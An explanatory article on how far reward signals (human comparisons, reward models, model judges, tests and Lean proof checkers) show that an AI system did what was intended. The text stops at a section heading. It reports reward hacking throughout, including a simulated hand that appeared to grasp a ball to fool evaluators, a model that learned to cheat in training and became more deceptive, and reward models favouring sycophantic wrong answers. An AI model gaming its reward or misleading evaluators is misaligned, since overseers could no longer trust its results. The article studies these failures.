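# How reliable reward signals are as evidence that an AI system did what was intended

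## How judgements become rewards and what a reward can show

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a score for each one, called the reward signal, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more common. In a board game, the rules determine the score. Most of what people want from an AI system, such as a useful answer or a clean table, can't be measured directly, so developers have to create a substitute score. They then treat a high score as evidence that the system did what they wanted, but how good that evidence is depends on how they made the score.

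An early case of misleading reward involved a simulated robot hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and video-game-playing agents on the judgements of people who watched them. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw only a flat image, approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which fixed this particular problem.

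The training procedure itself had worked. Evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, and the system produced more of them.

### From a comparison to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could also declare a tie or click "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to make comparisons consistently. People can also recognise a good result that they could neither demonstrate nor define. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI reported that a reward formula the researchers spent two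 hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant flip.

In an hour, though, a person can judge only a small part of what a system does in training. The robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while it learned to flip, and harder tasks need hundreds or thousands. So the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would pick. They used it to score everything the systems did, of which people judged less than 1%.

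Researchers later applied the same method to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Their contractors, about 40 in all, ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

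A reward model gives each output a single number, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the Elo system in chess estimates the chance that one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings.

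To fit the reward model, researchers adjust it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, which is the quantity that fitting pushes down, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If the evaluator chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the evaluator chose B, the loss is 2.13, and fitting lowers A's score and raises B's. To correct for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random in 10% of cases, since people slip at a steady rate however obvious the choice is. Under that assumption, no predicted probability can exceed 95%. The correction handles scattered slips, but when every evaluator errs in the same direction, as with the hand, the reward model learns the error as if it were a preference.

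The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero themselves, and they shifted the scale until answers written by their contractors averaged 0. They also compared only answers to the same prompt, so the data don't tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. And when both answers to a question are wrong, one is still chosen as the better answer. A high reward from such a model means that people would probably prefer this answer to the alternatives, but there is no threshold above which an answer counts as correct.

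### Training against the reward model

Researchers call the model in training the policy: a rule that turns a prompt into an answer. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm does not increase the bare score, however. Stiennon and colleagues used this quantity:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

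Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, π₀(y|x) is its probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more probable, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty subtracts 4.6β from the answer's reward.

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from its starting point. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates this with a developer who discards a model's answers until one falls in some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. If the model originally hit the set once in a thousand tries, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

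Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more for the reward's value as evidence, because a reward model's predictions tend to get worse on outputs unlike its training data. But the penalty does not address ordinary-looking outputs that evaluators misjudge, since the reward model may predict those misjudgements accurately.

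The other safeguard is to keep collecting new judgements during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

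Hired evaluators are one source of reward among several. The others in common use are:

- Model judges: a language model compares or grades the outputs in place of a person, and its blind spots enter the reward, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out.
- Rubrics: a judge, often a model, scores an output against a written list of criteria.
- Tests: a program runs code on test cases, compares a final answer with a key, or checks a formal proof.
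- User ratings: people vote between two chatbots' answers or upvote a post, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds implicit signals such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab.

### What can go missing between the wish and the number

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). R* is a score for what the trainer truly wants, whether or not anyone can observe it. R_human is the approval that evaluators actually give, usually as individuals under time pressure. R_train is the number that training increases, such as the output of a reward model. The evaluators' weaknesses affect R_human and, through it, R_train.

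Even R* depends on a decision about what counts as success. A lucky guess by a mathematics model is a success if the trainer wants right answers, but a failure if the trainer wants valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, their synthesis of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, that a check of the final answer will pass the guess even in the second case.

R_human can differ from R* because evaluators apply the wrong standard. In an earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers gave high marks to summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. After they introduced detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Effort can therefore narrow the gap, but the gap can also be deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues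 prioritised helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but told labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what they really cared about. Their labelers also had to guess what prompts meant, since customers had written most of them.

Evaluators cannot see everything the trainer cares about. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They asked instead about things a reader can see on the page, such as violent content. In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed the tasks' standard penalty for large torques, meaning forceful turning of the joints, because a person watching a video cannot directly see torques. Their written instructions told contractors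 to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes the robot hand as a case of partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened, so no function of what the evaluator sees can fully express how desirable the outcome was.

Evaluators can also miss errors they could have seen. Wen and colleagues gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness on the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, and 0.59 with a crude check that ran only the two easiest tests. The panel was small and the two correlations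 are close, but the students' approval seems to have followed success on the easy tests somewhat more closely than actual correctness.

Less may be lost between R_human and R_train, at least on familiar outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a generalisation test, reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for labelers whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% for other labelers. The models therefore predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler's choices did. Reward models discard the disagreement, though, because they combine the preferences of people who want different things into one number. None of these percentages measures accuracy with respect to R*, because labelers can agree unanimously and be wrong, as a panel watching the robot hand could have done.

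The hand and the endless Pong rallies need different fixes, although they look like similar failures. Anyone who watched the rallies could have rated them poorly, so R_human was sound, but R_train was wrong because no one had judged such play. More comparisons fix that. With the hand, R_train matched R_human, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the evaluators' mistake, so the researchers had to change what the evaluators could see.

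When the reward comes from tests, there is no step from R_human to R_train, because the test result is itself the reward. The step from R* remains, since somebody had to decide what the tests would cover.

People usually check a reward model on a fixed collection of outputs, but training pushes the policy toward outputs with the highest R_train. Some of these score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model or the evaluators overrate them. Average accuracy on the fixed collection can therefore overstate how accurate the reward is on the outputs the trained policy produces.

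### Approval as evidence of success

For a verdict of pass or fail, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved output really succeeded:

P(success | approved) = P(approved | success) × P(success) / P(approved)

In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 54 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. An approved answer therefore has an 87% chance of being correct (54 out of 62), up from 60% before the verdict.

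Now suppose that training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing without improving its knowledge of the subject, so that evaluators approve 60% of the wrong answers. They approve 54 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 62% to 78%, but approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because only 69% of approved answers are. Rejection is also weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because the share of rejected answers that are wrong has fallen from 84% to 73%.

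A trainer who watches only the approval rate cannot distinguish this from success. If the evaluators had stayed as accurate as before and the model had improved until 83% of its answers were correct, approval would also have reached 78%.

| | Answers that are correct | Approval of correct answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
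| Before training | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 87% |
| Wrong answers grow more convincing | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 69% |
| More answers are correct | 83% | 90% | 20% | 78% | 96% |

To tell the last two rows apart, someone has to check a sample of answers with a better method than the one that produced the approvals. Experimenters call the resulting trusted score a gold reward. For many real tasks, a gold reward is unavailable or too expensive to use often.

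How often the model is right matters as much as how accurate the evaluators are. If the model answers only 10% of a set of hard questions correctly, the evaluators in the first row will approve 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones in every 100. Two-thirds of the answers they approve are then wrong, even though their error rates have not changed. This assumes they judge hard answers as accurately as easy ones, which is probably optimistic.

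An evaluator's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it approves. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an evaluator distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones by subtracting this rate from the share of correct outputs it approves. The difference, called Youden's index or J, is 0.7 in the first row of the table and 0.3 in the second. At J = 0, approval carries no information, because approved answers are correct as often as answers in general. In the paper's mathematical model of training, the sign of J also determines the direction of learning. While J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a low value only slows this down.

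This result is reassuring because it implies that even the evaluators in the second row would still teach the model something. But it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being marked correct. If some wrong answers are much more persuasive than others, training can favour the persuasive ones, and the false positive rate then rises during training. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift, in which case J describes only the direction of learning at that moment.

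A verifier's error rate can change with the model it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without a reference answer, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. The comparison was between different models, and the strong ones presumably made fewer mistakes, so the figures do not show that approved answers became less reliable overall. Still, an error rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has directly measured how far fixed audits understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

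The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert traces the law to Goodhart's remark, in a work on British monetary management, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In AI training, the measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended effect.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving the intended effect. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with no human evaluator. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm got the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

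A developer can put pressure on a proxy without training a model. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the developer draws four answers, each with an independent 60% chance of being correct, and keeps one that the evaluators in the first row of the table approve, if there is one. The kept answer is approved 98% of the time and correct 86% of the time, up from 60% for a single answer. With more draws, the approval rate approaches 100%, but the chance that the kept answer is correct levels off at 87%, the share of approved answers that are correct. If a pass-or-fail evaluator has fixed error rates, extra draws therefore bring a limited gain but do not make the kept answer less likely to be correct.

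When a reward model grades n answers, the highest score may go to an answer the model overrates, and a larger n gives such answers more chances to score highest.

Best-of-n applies fairly weak optimisation pressure. Its KL divergence is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.6 nats for four draws, and OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 draws. Developers who want to go further generally use reinforcement learning. If they continue past the point where the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward starts to fall, the result is overoptimisation, for which researchers have since worked out formulas. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model becomes better at earning the reward even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the reward measures.

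## The case that evaluator approval is usable evidence

Developers train AI systems on human judgements largely because the alternatives are often worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer writing a reward formula would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation might reward something else. Demonstration doesn't always work either, because a person can't easily show a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. But someone who watches two attempts can usually tell which went better, as with the backflip. Even imperfect approval is useful if it tracks the intended effect better than the available formulas and examples do, and if trainers can correct it when it goes wrong.

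### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the system, trained it on comparisons alone, and then used the score as a gold reward to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score. The researchers also had a program answer the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher score. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, though, people did clearly better than the program, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal.

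Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the system beat a standard algorithm that learned from the real score. In Q*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The labour was cheap, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

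Summaries have no built-in score, so researchers had often measured their quality with ROUGE, a formula that counts overlap with a human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had learned by imitation. On summaries from a model trained on feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. A reward model trained on human comparisons agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those same summaries.

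Their project gathered about 65,000 comparisons. Labelers compared models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) 61% of the time, and those of an imitation-trained model ten times as large 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rate for a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

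The labelers' choices helped the models write better than the examples they had started from, which is some evidence that judging is easier than producing. The test isn't clean, because the labelers hadn't written those examples and the researchers couldn't afford to buy an equal amount of high-quality writing to train on instead.

In the best-known result, from Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. To test whether the model had only learned the tastes of the people who trained it, the researchers hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same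 rate. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original labelers did.

The models also improved on measures other than overall preference. On tasks where an answer should use only information in the prompt, the rate of made-up facts fell from 41% to 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the models improved by a small but significant amount. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size even though labelers strongly preferred it.

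### Averaging out random errors

Labelers often disagree, but much of their disagreement seems random. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time.

A rough calculation gives almost the same rise, assuming that each comparison has one right answer and everyone errs independently. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies that each is right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. By the same reasoning, a labeler is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three labelers about 92%. That majority would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed, although the calculation can't detect errors that everyone shares.

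Trainers usually collect one opinion on each of many pairs rather than several on the same pair. Fitting the reward model then averages over these opinions, since a careless choice on one pair tends to offset a careless choice on another. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Excluding the labelers with the poorest agreement didn't help either. However, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

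### Refreshing the reward model, and later methods

The early language projects updated the reward model with large batches of new judgements as the policy changed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each pair an evaluator would choose, and the evaluator received the pair on which those predictions varied most. This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional one that used 200,000, all collected before training.

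Extrapolating from their results, Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold advantage at a million comparisons. Their evaluator was a larger reward model rather than a person. It had been trained on real human choices, and it both made the choices during training and judged the final results. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a policy can learn an evaluator's preferences, not whether those preferences match the intended effect.

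New judgements may also fail to correct behaviour outside the situations that people judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, describes Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive in general. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

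Developers have since changed other parts of the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward but simplifies the reinforcement learning by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Both methods simplify training or reduce the compute it needs, but neither makes the underlying judgements more accurate. Developers also now use model judges, rubrics and tests for much of the judging.

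### Features nobody meant to reward

The main objection to relying on approval is that many errors in a reward model are systematic. The model learns to reward any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If the better answers in the data tend to be longer, length alone can earn reward.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. Overall, it did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the improved versions 84.1% of the time. When the edits shortened a summary, people still preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

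Six years later, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, they gave each reward model school maths problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of similar length, and the correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

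| Bias | What the five reward models did | Effect of a simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller gap between long and short answers |
| Expressed doubt | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a hedge | Smaller penalty for hedging in all five |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option | Clear improvement in three models |
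| Agreement with the user | On questions they had judged correctly, they preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time once the user suggested it | No reduction without other losses |
| Model style | Rewards correlated weakly (about 0.1 on average) with how typical an answer was of a particular language model, and by 0.2 to 0.4 for some models | Fein and colleagues argue that a simple correction can't work |

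The newer models' bias against long answers seems to have come from their developers' efforts to remove the opposite bias by curating the training data. Some of the resulting models would choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger bias, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Some months later, OpenAI noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which made them nearly 80 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere.

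To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward signal, which developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The developers wanted playful language, and creature metaphors were presumably an easy way to supply it.

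Only outputs under the Nerdy prompt earned this reward, but the habit then spread to outputs without the prompt, where mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found creature words in many of the example answers for training GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training examples and strengthen the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. This bias was mostly harmless and easy to measure, because it involved only a handful of words. A reward that slightly favoured misleading answers would probably have been much harder to trace.

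### Which biases can be corrected

Defenders of evaluator approval can reply that the goblins show the method working, since people noticed a fault, traced it to a particular reward and removed it. Researchers have also developed general tools for such repairs.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation of an answer, which is a list of numbers, h. For length, they averaged h over padded correct answers and over concise ones, took the difference between the averages, and rescaled it to give a direction, p. They then replaced h with

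h − α(p·h)p

The term p·h measures how far the answer lies along the length direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the edit removes the representation's entire component along p. In a typical reward model the reward is a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, so the edit subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from it. The reduction depends on both how far the answer lies along the length direction and how strongly the model rewards that direction. If the model penalises length, w·p is negative and the same edit raises the reward.

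Applying the corrections for length, doubt and position together lowered average accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, although such benchmarks don't always predict how a trained policy will perform. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

But the right strength depends on the model. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models preferred "high confidence" labels on answers to questions the models could judge correctly. At α = 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

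*BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights w instead of h, and can adapt them to a new set of answers without data on which ones people preferred. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs.

These corrections work best when a bias can be separated from quality. Agreement with the user can't be, because a good answer agrees when the user is right. Fein and colleagues couldn't make reward models less favourable to wrong suggestions without also making them less favourable to right ones or causing other losses.

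Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every token, or word fragment, it wrote. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging, when reward models already favour answers that don't hedge.

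Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what the policy produces once it trains on the corrected reward, so researchers have to check those new outputs for several biases at once. Among 30 published correction methods, Lamparth's team found none that reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. Twelve did report better results from the trained or selected outputs, so some of them may well have succeeded.

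As with the robot hand, more comparisons don't remove a bias that the evaluators share. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality, plus a bonus that everyone gives for a confident tone, plus a random error. Averaging n independent scores divides the typical random error by √n and leaves the bonus unchanged. If the random error is typically 2 points and the bonus is half a point, averaging 100 scores reduces the error to 0.2 points. A confident answer that is 0.4 points worse than an unconfident one will usually get the higher average score, and more scores make this more likely.

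Methods that judge reward models against human choices will also miss such a bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches automatically for biases nobody has thought to look for. It proposes reasons for a reward model's choices and tests them by editing the answers, but it counts a reason as a possible bias only where the reward model disagreed with people. It could therefore expose a preference for goblins that people don't share, but not a preference for a confident tone if people have it too. Fein and colleagues used questions whose correct answers they already knew, so they could show that reward models favour confident wrong answers.

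## The case for rewarding results a machine can check

When a question has a known answer, a program can score the reply without relying on anyone's opinion of it. The program compares the reply with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A reply earns nothing for sounding confident, being long, or agreeing with the user. Developers use verifiable rewards mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check large numbers of results.

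### Outcomes instead of opinions

The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest argument for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and calls it good is prejudging the cake. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, which is a signal based on the action's consequences. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits how well a system can perform, because the system can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

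Their examples come from systems that learned by trial and error. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. A panel of experts rating each move would presumably have given some of those strategies low scores.

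Raters can recognise results they couldn't have produced, as with the backflip, so they hold a system back only when they fail to recognise an improvement. The argument therefore matters most for work at or beyond the edge of expert knowledge.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to popularise verifiable rewards in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason largely through rewards for correct mathematical answers and code that passed tests. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek as saying of the model that "we simply provide it with the right incentives" rather than teaching it how to solve a problem.

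Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and three match the answer key, so the average reward is 0.375. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. A correct solution scores 0.625 above average and a wrong one 0.375 below, so training makes the correct solutions more probable without anyone having to judge the reasoning. But if all eight solutions fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. That is a serious drawback in long tasks, where success may be rare and the reward arrives only at the end. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that an attempt that locates the fault in a program but doesn't finish the repair can get the same zero as one that only searches unrelated files.

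A grounded reward can also be the wrong one. The robot arm that turned its block upside down was responding to a measurement of the block's position, not a rater's judgement. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a language tutor for exam results and a health assistant for changes in heart rate, sleep and activity, but these are all proxies too. To address this, they propose a reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, then adapts to the user's satisfaction. This would need much less human judgement than rating every answer, but it would still depend on users noticing when something had gone wrong. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people will have fewer chances to intervene when systems act on their own for long periods.

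### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers. People, and now AI systems, write theorems and their proofs in a programming language called Lean. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)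 reports that they ran it through several independently developed checkers, so that a bug in one couldn't by itself let an error through. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers a fallible evaluator approves can be wrong, as in the earlier example of hard questions. A checker that never approves a wrong proof avoids this problem, and the benefit of extra attempts doesn't level off. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one, and the checker will pick it out.

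Lean's kernel, though, certifies only the statement as someone wrote it. A theorem that begins "for every even prime number greater than 2" is provable whatever comes next, because no such number exists. A mistake in a definition can make the formal version of a famous conjecture just as easy to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof. Someone therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

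For the Riemann hypothesis, this step was fairly easy. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so mathematicians could examine it before any proof depended on it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in the library. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an added axiom could assume the conclusion.

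An OpenAI result on Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics, has led to a dispute over whether the formal theorem matches the intended claim. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code was released, Woit (2026) objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. The objection concerns what the theorem means, so rerunning the checker can't settle it.

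A checked proof doesn't show that the prose accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

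Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different method. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. A pass from Lean is therefore excellent evidence that the AI did what was intended if the trainer wants true theorems, but much weaker evidence if the trainer wants correct written explanations.

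### How a software test becomes a reward

Most software has no formal statement of everything it should do, so programmers test it on examples. Many training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, report faults and submit repairs, often with new tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the group that develops Alibaba's language models, describes how to turn one of these repairs into a training task:

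1. A program separates the programmer's change into the repair itself and the new tests.
2. It restores the code to its state before the repair and runs the tests, which must fail.
3. It applies the repair and runs the tests again, and this time they must pass.
4. In training, the model receives the faulty code and a description of the problem, and earns the reward if its own change passes the tests.

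A model could earn the reward by doing nothing if the tests already passed before the repair, and even the original programmer's solution would go unrewarded if they still failed afterwards. Many tasks also include older tests that passed both before and after the repair, to catch changes that break something else.

This procedure shows that the tests can distinguish one faulty version of the code from one repaired version, but they may still misjudge other solutions. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts numbers. Tests that use only positive numbers will pass a function that mishandles negative ones. This is a false positive, and training on it makes the mistake more common. Tests can also produce false negatives, where a correct solution fails and training discourages good work. For example, a test that requires one exact wording for an error message will fail a function that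 sorts correctly but words the message differently.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

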